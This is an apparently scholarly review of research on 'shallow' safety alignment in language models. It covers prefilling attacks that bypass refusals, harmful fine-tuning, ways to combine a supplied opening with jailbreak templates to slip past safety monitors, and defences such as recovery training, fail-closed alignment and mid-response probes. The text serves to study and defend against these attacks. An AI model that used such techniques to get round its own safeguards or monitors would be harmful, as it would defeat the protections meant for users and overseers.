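Aligned models seldom write harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write one for each HEx-PHI instruction. They then ran the aligned and base versions of Llama and Gemma over these answers and computed the divergence between each pair's next-token predictions at every position. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

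If safety training is concentrated in the first tokens of a response, an aligned model should behave much like its base model after those tokens. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from near zero with no supplied tokens to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens. A GPT-4 judge graded each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a looser standard would give higher rates.

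Fine-tuning that undoes safety training also mainly affects the opening of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model's probabilities changed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found a similar decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 by the twentieth token, which is still well above zero. In the two-way example, a divergence of 0.5 would correspond to raising the probability of refusal from 20% to 66%. Some of this late difference may be unrelated to safety, since KL divergence counts every change in wording. The tokens that the base model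 most often favoured over the aligned one were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words.

Another experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that part of the difference between the base and aligned models later in a response does matter for safety. At each step, they further lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, which exaggerates whatever training had changed. With four harmful tokens supplied, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If the two models had been identical after the opening, the method would have had no effect there.

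Outside researchers can only make these comparisons on open models that come with a base version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but says it does not establish that training changes only style or that safety is merely a filter attached to the model. The pattern also appears outside safety. Qi and colleagues note that earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, which was not about harmful requests, found that the effects of alignment training fade over the course of a response.

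### Why training might leave later tokens unchanged

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the responses models are trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, and people don't naturally write responses that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow one.

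More formal explanations concern the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each small change training makes to a model's weights. Every token in a training response contributes to the gradient. If late tokens contribute almost nothing, training has little direct effect on the model's predictions there.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from rₜ, the probability that the finished response will be harmful given its first t tokens. The "harm information" at a position is the average squared change in this probability:

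Iₜ = average of (rₜ − rₜ₋₁)²

Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and then always gives a harmful answer, and otherwise opens with "I" and always refuses. Then r₀ is 0.4, and r₁ is 1 after "Sure" and 0 after "I". I₁ = 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, which is the entire variance of the outcome, and I₂, I₃ and all later terms are zero.

Young analyses training that minimises average harm plus a penalty for departing from the base model. The gradient from position t depends on how strongly the choice of token there is associated with rₜ, and it is zero where harm information is zero. Young calls the last position with any harm information the harm horizon, and concludes that the trained model stays close to the base model beyond it.

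This conclusion depends on the assumption that the opening largely determines whether a response is harmful. That assumption is also the third premise of the argument for scoring prompts, so Young's theorem can't be used as evidence for the premise. If some responses only become harmful late, the theorem implies that training does get a signal at those late positions. Another problem with the account is that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a change that improves the first token can also alter later predictions, even if the later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Harm information also can't explain why the effects of training fade in harmless text too.

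Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that covers harmless text as well. It rests on what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue a response in the way it began. The argument has four steps:

1. After the first few tokens of a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is very small.
2. When a token's probability is close to 1, changing its score barely changes the probability. The rate of change is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99.
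3. Late probabilities are therefore insensitive to changes in the weights. Their gradient is at most C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how quickly the scores can change.
4. A small training step leaves late predictions almost as certain as before, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.

Lyu and colleagues apply this to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

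The measurements don't support step 1 as stated. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well, and that the result supports a softer version of the assumption. But if ε is 0.5, then C√(2ε) equals C, a limit that holds for any model, consistent or not. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for a model with these probabilities. It also limits the contribution of each late token separately, so many small contributions could add up over a long refusal. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long.

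The basic idea may still be right. Once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are fairly predictable, so training has less to correct in them than in the first few.

Bach and colleagues attribute this concentration to sequential training itself. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because fewer tokens come before them and because they influence every later prediction. On this view, the training signal weakens at later positions, so safety training remains incomplete for later tokens.

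I find no support for this decay in how transformers work, because attention connects any two positions directly.

The paths from the first and hundredth tokens back to the prompt pass through the same number of layers. The argument would also apply to anything else a model learns, but models do learn to write long, well-organised answers.

Bach and colleagues' indicator of incomplete training is also hard to interpret. They count "base-favored tokens", which are more probable in the base model than in the aligned one. The count would include harmful tokens that training had successfully suppressed, and it would be zero if training had changed nothing.

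Training on standard refusals may also teach a model a different kind of shortcut. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that when the target is a stock refusal opening, the model learns to rely more on simple cues, such as the word "exploit", than on the intent of the request. Once the simple cues produce the right opening, little gradient remains for learning anything subtler. The argument rests on a heuristic analysis of a simplified model, but it would fit Karne's finding that softly worded requests often get past a model's refusals. *Alignment-weighted DPO* uses "shallow" in another sense, for refusals that don't depend on reasoning. Switching off neurons important for reasoning left a model's safety behaviour largely intact. Both kinds of shallowness concern how a model comes to refuse, and a model could have either one without its alignment being confined to the first few tokens.

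### Training a model to turn back

Training on examples in which a response changes course partway through should have little effect if late positions are inherently hard to train, but it should work if the problem is only that existing training data provides no signal to change the model's behavior there.

Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the prompt, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Training rewarded only the refusal, so the model learned to break off the harmful answer but not to write it. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, Qi and colleagues also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

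| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. Training can therefore affect late positions, which is evidence against the explanation by Bach and colleagues and for the simpler one about missing examples. The model's win rate against an older model on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

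Lyu and colleagues tested how far this kind of training generalises. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, then inserted harmful text at the start of a response or partway through a refusal.

| Fine-tuned on | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
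| Refusals after harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With plain refusal training, placing a refusal before the harmful text made almost no difference. Training on harmful starts helped a great deal, but less when the harmful text came later. Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in this training, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number, so their original method might work better against longer passages.

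The training in the bottom row samples 32 random positions in each refusal, picks the one where the model most strongly favours continuing the harmful text, and trains the model to refuse from there. This gave the best protection against harmful text inside a refusal on all three models tested. On Gemma-2-9b, however, it did worse than training on harmful starts when the harmful text came first. With 25 tokens of harmful text, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after training on harmful starts.

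Recovery training can also make a model refuse too much. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used it as a baseline on five models. Llama3-8B answered 98% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest before the training and only 26% afterwards. Its score for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. These drops are much larger than the loss Qi and colleagues measured on Llama-2, so testing general instruction-following on one model was not enough to reveal them.

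### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

If a few opening tokens carry most of a model's safety, keeping them stable should protect it from harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues do this by multiplying the training signal at each position by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ × [ln p_aligned(yₜ) − ln p_new(yₜ)])

Here σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), p_aligned is the token's probability under the original aligned model, and p_new is its probability under the model being fine-tuned. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 at positions 2 to 5 but 0.89 at later positions.

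After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the standard method and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constraint also made harmless fine-tuning safer. Training Llama to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate to 23.4% with the standard method but only 3.2% with the constraint, while the summarisation score was almost the same (51.7 and 50.1). The constraint had a larger effect on mathematics problems, where it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

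This is good evidence that the opening tokens have a causal role, because the constraint left the rest of the response almost free to change. For the same reason, the constraint should offer little protection when a user supplies the opening.

### Redundant refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong look for robustness in a model's internal features rather than in token positions. In the four models they examined, removing a single direction from the hidden states disabled refusal. They call this fail-open alignment, because the model complies when one component fails. With fail-closed alignment, the model would still refuse through other mechanisms.

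Their method trains a model in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that drives refusal, removes it and all the directions found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed directions, each hidden state h becomes

h − QQᵀh

The training applies this at every layer and token position for harmful prompts. In the finished version of Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%.

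Across five models, six attacks that rewrite or add to the prompt succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.1% after recovery training. Much of this gap came from Gemma2-9B, where recovery training barely helped and the attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time on average. On the other four models, the average was about 0.9%, compared with about 4.0% after recovery training.

Coalson and Hong also supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Their training reduced average attack success from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 percentage points in the average.

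Llama3-8B also had the lowest attack success rate under the prompt attacks, at 0.5%. A model can therefore have several independent refusal mechanisms and still continue a harmful answer once the answer has begun. One likely reason is that the training examples always place the refusal directly after the prompt, so the model is never trained to refuse later. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may still need training on supplied openings. They tested only models that do not write out reasoning before they answer.

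*Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, combines the two approaches in a method called DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and positions and also trains on supplied openings. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, the six prompt attacks had an average success rate of 3.3% against it.

### Harmful continuations that remain close behind

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* objects to recovery training because a model can respond to a harmful opening with a refusal almost every time and still give harmful continuations the next-highest probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls how it selects tokens, so they can make it skip the most likely continuation.

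Young's analysis helps explain why this happens. Young proposes a penalty for giving low probability to "recovery tokens", such as those that begin an apology, after a harmful opening. Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds a constant β to the log-odds of recovery, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. If the base model has a 1% chance of producing a recovery token and β is 7, the chance rises to about 92%. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the most likely harmful continuation remains the most likely of them.

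Under ordinary sampling, this may not matter much. If the remaining 8% chance of not recovering applied independently at each position, the model would go three tokens in a row without recovering only about 0.06% of the time. Someone who controls which tokens are selected doesn't depend on chance, so a low probability offers much less protection.

The proposed remedy, called PRESTO, is to match both the probabilities and the ranking of tokens to the intended ones. In practice, it limits the model's attention to supplied harmful tokens. Across three open models, it improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for harmful responses, by up to 4.7 times under this kind of attack.

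### How much the opening settles

Shallow alignment supports the third premise, that a response continues to refuse or comply as it began, more strongly for refusals than for compliance. The aligned Llama and Gemma models gave no harmful responses after any of the refusal openings that Qi and colleagues supplied. But after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a response with the highest harm grade only 57% of the time.

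Even after a model starts to refuse, it can abandon the refusal if the text that follows contradicts it. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 25 harmful tokens had about the same effect after part of a refusal as at the start of the response, which suggests that recent text can influence the model more than the opening does. But the researchers inserted those tokens, so the experiments didn't measure how often a model abandons a refusal on its own.

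The premise also becomes less true as safety training improves. Suppose two versions of a model each begin 2% of sampled responses by complying. With shallow alignment, 57% of those openings lead to harmful responses, for an overall rate of 1.14%. With recovery training, only 4.5% do, for an overall rate of 0.09%. These figures assume that the model's own compliant openings have the same effect as supplied ones. A score that predicts only how a response will begin would be the same for both versions, although the version with shallow alignment produces harmful responses about 13 times as often.

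## Responses whose opening is supplied by the user

Prefilling has everyday uses. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended that developers building on its Claude models write the first words of Claude's response to force a data format, skip introductory remarks or keep Claude in character during role play.

Prefilling can also get around a refusal. If safety training mainly teaches a model how to begin its response, that training has little effect when the user writes the beginning. The user doesn't have to disguise the request or know anything about the model's weights. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the past uses of prefilling, and the technique works the same way on necessary ones.

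Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can prefill, because they build the token sequence the model receives. Users of a hosted model can prefill only if the provider's API accepts a partly written response. Users of an ordinary chat window normally can't, because the software adds the marker that opens the model's turn after the user's message.

### How often it works

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) describe tests they ran on a leading open-weight model for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they supplied the opening of its response, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. They used the same short text every time, so they didn't have to adapt the attack to each request.

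These two rates also put an upper limit on how often the model would write such an opening itself. If it does so with probability q, and then gives harmful help with probability r, direct requests must lead to harmful help at least q × r of the time. If r is 0.994 and the rate for direct requests is 0.003, q is at most about 0.3%. This estimate is rough because it treats all requests as alike and takes the highest reported rate as typical. Both rates can be true of one model because prefilling makes it continue from an opening that it would almost never have chosen.

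A score that correctly predicted the model's response to direct requests would therefore be off by a factor of about 330 when the user supplies the opening. The developer also cannot fix the problem in copies people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI evaluation, makes this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro and adds that people with little skill can reuse a fixed attack text once someone has shared it.

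Much longer openings test whether a model will stop after it appears to have written a lot of harmful text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the first part of each answer as if those models had written it, and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

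When users supplied the first 25 tokens of the response, refusal rates on the AdvBench set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than these models when the supplied text was short, but less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues' recovery training raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 500 supplied tokens from 0.4% to 58.1%. The training taught the model to stop where it otherwise would have continued, but it still refused less often as the supplied text grew longer.

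These results measure something different from the FAR.AI test. A person who already has 500 tokens of a harmful answer needs the model less, and a response without a refusal phrase is not always harmful. The long openings are therefore better evidence of how a model's safety training generalises than of how dangerous an attack would be in practice. A short opening that agrees to the request but contains no harmful information is a more realistic threat.

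### A high harm score before a harmful answer

Prefilling leaves the hidden states over the prompt unchanged, so it can't hide a request from the model. The model might still comply because those hidden states contained only a weak signal that the request was harmful.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this possibility on four small open models. For each model, Kwon trained a harm probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The models then answered harmful requests with and without a supplied opening, which was the same few words of agreement for every request.

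| Model | Refusals, no opening supplied | Refusals, opening supplied | Average harm score when the model complied | Average harm score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The models complied with requests that their own hidden states clearly marked as harmful. The attack did not change the scores, but Kwon notes that this follows from the architecture and is not a discovery. Refused requests scored about as high, but this comparison adds little because "refused" means refused without the supplied opening, so most of the same requests appear in both groups.

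Kwon counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so evasive or garbled answers could have been counted as compliance. To check, Kwon had Qwen2.5-1.5B write longer responses to 50 of the requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused two, and 45 of the other 48 responses contained coherent harmful content. For the other three models, an automatic rule found substantive harmful help in 69% to 95% of the responses that weren't refusals.

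The attack was weaker on two larger models. With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests and Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 15%. Refusal rates also varied with the wording of the opening, from 0% to 37% across six versions, though most were 7% or lower.

### Restoring refusal during the first few tokens

Kwon then tried to undo the attack from inside Qwen2.5-1.5B. The harm probe defines a direction in the hidden states, d, along which harmful and harmless requests differ. At chosen positions in the response, Kwon changed each hidden state h in one layer to

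h + αcd

where d has length 1, c is the typical length of a hidden state in that layer, and α sets the strength. If the missing harm signal in the response explains the compliance, adding it back should make the model refuse.

In layer 12, with α set to 1, refusals rose to 48%. Any large disturbance might interrupt a harmful answer, so Kwon also added random vectors of the same size, perpendicular to d. These produced refusals 14% of the time on average, although the rates for individual vectors ranged from 0% to 60%. The harm direction therefore had an effect beyond disruption, producing refusals 34 percentage points more often than the random vectors did (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). When Kwon calculated the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the corresponding rates were 42% and 13%.

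To find out which positions mattered, Kwon repeated the test over different parts of a 22-token window made up of the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Positions where Kwon added the harm direction | Strength (α) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| All 22 | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| All 22 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Every other position | 1 | 1% |
| Every other position | 2 | 48% |

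Adding the direction over the first half of the window worked as well as adding it over the whole window, while adding it over the second half did almost nothing, even at twice the strength. The total amount added can't explain this difference, because adding the direction at half strength over all 22 positions had no effect. Adding it only at the position where the response begins restored just 9% of refusals, so the effect extends over several tokens.

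"First half" here means about 11 tokens, four of them supplied by the attacker, so the experiment doesn't compare the first and second halves of a full-length answer. In a follow-up test, the first third was enough.

The supplied tokens are also essential to the result. Adding the direction only at positions the model wrote itself restored at most 3% of refusals. Adding it at the supplied positions and the first token after them restored 10%, and continuing through the early response raised this to 57%. Refusal seems to require a changed signal at both the supplied opening and the tokens immediately after it.

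A longer and more committal opening was harder to reverse. The same intervention restored 86% of refusals after a one-word opening but only 6% to 12% after an opening that promised detailed instructions. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 0.7 also made the intervention less effective, reducing refusals from 50% to 21%, but the attack worked just as well.

Kwon got a stronger result by using the difference between the model's average hidden state when refusing and when complying:

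d_reverse = s_plain − s_attack

Here s_plain is the average over the early part of responses with no supplied opening, which were refusals, and s_attack is the average over the same part of responses under attack. Kwon calculated these from 260 requests and tested the result on 100 others. Adding d_reverse over the first half of the response raised refusals from about 0% to 74%. Adding it over the whole response gave 78%, and adding a random vector of the same size gave 0%. On harmless prompts, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini gave similar results.

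It isn't surprising that this worked so well, since the model was already writing a refusal in the responses that produced s_plain. The difference therefore includes whatever the model computes while writing a refusal, as well as any earlier decision to refuse. The experiment shows that a change over the first few tokens can reverse the attack, but not what makes a model refuse in the first place.

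### Claims that failed their controls

Some of Kwon's most striking results did not hold up under closer checks. For example, replacing the hidden state at the start of the response with the average from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did replacing it with the average from harmless prompts. Both replacements broke the continuation, so the supplied words no longer kept the model answering and it went back to refusing.

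The measured strength of the harm signal at the start of the response depended mostly on which words were there. It was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but it fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon supplied an opening that introduced a fun fact. The drop from 2.80 to 0.22 is therefore not a direct measurement of the attack suppressing the signal.

Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. That conclusion rested on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, measured on XSTest. Many of the refused XSTest questions were harmless but contained alarming words, so the refusal direction had partly captured that vocabulary. In a better-controlled comparison, Kwon divided AdvBench requests into those with and without such words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them, and the average harm scores were 0.983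 and 0.982, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues reported a similarly low cosine for Llama 2, but their result has more support because they also tested how each direction affected the model's judgements of harm. Kwon's correction is still a good reason not to treat a low cosine alone as evidence of separate mechanisms.

Adding the harm direction everywhere, including the prompt, restored 58% of refusals to harmful requests but made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones, too many for a useful defence. Adding it only to the response restored 48% of refusals to harmful requests and kept refusals of harmless ones to 12%.

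### Ordinary continuation of text

A supplied opening could work by suppressing the model's safety mechanism. It could also work because language models tend to continue text the way it began, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Kwon tried to distinguish between these explanations by preventing early response tokens from drawing on the supplied opening.

For each position j in the supplied opening, Kwon changed the attention score aⱼ to

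aⱼ + ln(1 − λ)

This multiplies the position's share of the attention by 1 − λ before softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. With λ = 1, the position gets no weight. If the supplied opening originally had 20% of the total weight, λ = 0.5 would reduce it to 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%.

Blocking this attention for the first few generated tokens raised refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, and the model refused only 1% of the time. Blocking this attention later in the response or reducing it by half had almost no effect.

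The decisive comparison was with base models, which have no trained safety mechanism to suppress. Kwon measured how often the responses contained harmful instructions.

| Model | Under attack | Attention to the opening blocked early | Same amount blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

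The base models depended on the supplied opening about as much as the aligned one did, so ordinary continuation is enough to explain most of the effect. There may not be much of a safety process operating after the opening for an attacker to defeat.

Safety training still made some difference. When Kwon blocked attention to the opening, some probability moved away from tokens that continued the answer. Refusal tokens received a share of 0.24 in the aligned model and 0.03 in the base model. Kwon interprets this as a learned tendency to fall back on refusal once the opening loses its influence. The measurement can't show whether the opening was actively suppressing that tendency or only making other words more likely.

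Blocking attention also left most of the compliance unexplained. It greatly reduced harmful content in the aligned 7B model, but the model refused only 24% of the time. Part of the reason is that the intervention came too late to change the first token the model wrote, because the probabilities for that token come from the hidden state at the last supplied token. Once the model has added its own words of agreement, later tokens can draw on those words instead.

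### When the opening leaves the outcome open

Under the full attack, the model complied with nearly every request, so the harm scores had almost no variation to predict. Kwon therefore used a weaker opening that acknowledged the question without agreeing to answer it. With this opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29.

The harm score predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.63 in layer 12 and 0.72 in the best layer. Requests that scored as more harmful were somewhat more likely to end in refusal. Prompt length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. This suggests that the prompt representation still has some influence when the supplied opening doesn't push strongly towards compliance.

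With only 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers, an AUROC of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.76 by a standard approximation, so the true value could be close to chance. The figure of 0.72 is probably too high because Kwon chose the layer that gave the best result. A probe trained to predict refusal itself, which could combine many directions, reached about 0.85, though 70 examples are few for such a probe.

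Nearly all the harmful requests in Kwon's study came from AdvBench. The detailed experiments covered only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and most used greedy decoding. The finding that a supplied opening bypasses refusal is secure, because other studies found the same in many models. Kwon's explanation is that the model continues the supplied text as it would any other. This is plausible for larger models too, but the evidence for it comes only from models with up to 7 billion parameters.

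### What this means for scoring prompts

Prefilling is a counterexample to the second premise of the argument for scoring prompts, because a model can refuse a prompt on its own but comply after a prefill, even though the prompt's representation is the same. Kwon's probes were nearly perfect on plain requests for every model in the study, yet the models' refusal rates under attack ranged from 0% to 24%. An accurate harm score for the prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model resists a supplied opening.

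Evaluating a model on prompts alone is reasonable for a hosted service that rejects prefilled responses, because the model writes the whole response. It isn't enough for open-weight models, whose users can supply any opening. Anyone who ranks such models by prompt scores, as Lin and colleagues propose with *N-GLARE*, would need to show that the ranking also holds under prefilling.

Prompt scoring is an attractive defence against supplied openings. The model's architecture prevents an opening from changing the hidden states over the prompt, so a monitor that reads only those states will give a request the same score with or without the opening. The same is true of a separate classifier that reads only the prompt's text.

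Prefilling makes this kind of monitor more useful. Karne found that safety monitors mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway, so many of their alarms are redundant. When the user supplies the opening, the model no longer refuses those requests, and the monitor can stop answers that nothing else would have stopped.

A monitor can be immune to prefilling and still miss many harmful requests. Kwon's probe flagged every AdvBench request with no false alarms on Alpaca prompts, but those two sets are easy to tell apart. On harmful XSTest prompts, which are worded differently, its average score was only 0.49. Adding another source of harmful requests to the training data raised this score to 0.89, but it also raised false alarms on harmless XSTest questions from 12% to 64%.

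An attacker can also combine a supplied opening with soft wording or a jailbreak template, like those in Doda's study. The wording or template may get the request past the monitor, and the opening then keeps the model from refusing. The attacker no longer needs one prompt that defeats both. This weakens a service that relies on the monitor and the model to each block requests the other misses.

The monitor must also read the right token. Many probes use the last token of the input, which is normally the last prompt token. When a user prefills the response, the last token is part of the prefilled text instead, and the protection disappears. A developer can avoid this by fixing the probe's position at the last prompt token before adding any response tokens. None of this restrains someone who runs the model privately without the monitor.

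### Checking again partway through

Safety training makes a model likely to refuse just after the marker that opens its turn. Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, a method that inserts this marker again partway through the response to trigger the same tendency there. The model can then also take into account everything in the response so far.

One of the two versions, called "rethinking", makes a temporary copy of the response at regular intervals, adds the marker to it, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response. This version requires no training and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

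The other version adds the marker but writes nothing after it. A linear probe reads the hidden state at the marker and determines whether generation stops. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, taking a reading every 25 tokens. In validation, it was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes that read the last ordinary response token were consistently worse.

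The table shows how both versions compared with other defences on Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens. The last two columns show how often each method refused or flagged harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from XSTest.

| Method | AdvBench stopped | HEx-PHI stopped | MMLU false alarms | XSTest false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
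| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model to judge its response | 99.2% | 95.0% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 94.6% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

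The probe did best overall, and it kept working with up to 2,500 supplied tokens. It also held up under later fine-tuning. With 100 supplied tokens, the refusal rate of the model with recovery training fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of training on harmless instructions. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

The comparison leaves out a simpler defence, a monitor that reads only the prompt. The attacks in the table use plain harmful requests, so such a monitor might have caught most of them before the response began. The method has a clearer advantage when an attacker has changed the prompt. Across four such attacks, running the probe every 25 tokens reduced the average success rate on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

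Zhang and colleagues explain this advantage by saying that harmful and harmless conversations are hard to separate at the end of the prompt and become easier to separate as the response continues. Part of their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states. Groups that overlap in such a plot may still be easy to separate in the full set of dimensions, so the plot doesn't show that a good prompt probe would fail. Their claim that separation improves later in the response is more plausible, because the response itself adds evidence of harm.

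Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response is, because the model keeps its earlier computations and only has to process the inserted marker. A separate classifier must read the whole response, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for 10,000 tokens. If a system checked a 10,000-token response every 100 tokens, the probe would add about 2.5 seconds in total, while a separate classifier that started from the beginning each time would add roughly 25 seconds. The rethinking version is slower than the probe because it may write 20 extra tokens at every check.

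Harmful text can reach the user between checks, up to 99 tokens of it if the checks are 100 tokens apart. The probe also requires access to hidden states, which outside users of commercial models don't have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls an open-weight model can turn the checks off.

### Providers that no longer accept prefilled responses

A company that hosts its own model can reject prefilled responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 5 February 2026 without support for prefilling. The restriction covers all Claude models from version 4.6 onwards and Claude Mythos Preview, which return an error if a request ends with a partly written response. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that it still applies to those newer models.

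Anthropic explains the change by saying that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and doesn't present it as a safety measure. Developers can ask for a format directly or use a feature that forces the response to fit a given structure. The change still blocks the simplest form of the attack on these models. It also prevents outside researchers from using the public interface to test whether the models would resist a supplied opening better than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

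The restriction has gaps. Earlier Claude models that are still available accept prefilled responses, and developers can still include messages written in Claude's name earlier in a conversation. Anthropic advises developers who want to continue an interrupted response to put the end of it in a new user message and ask Claude to carry on. An attacker could do the same with an invented response.

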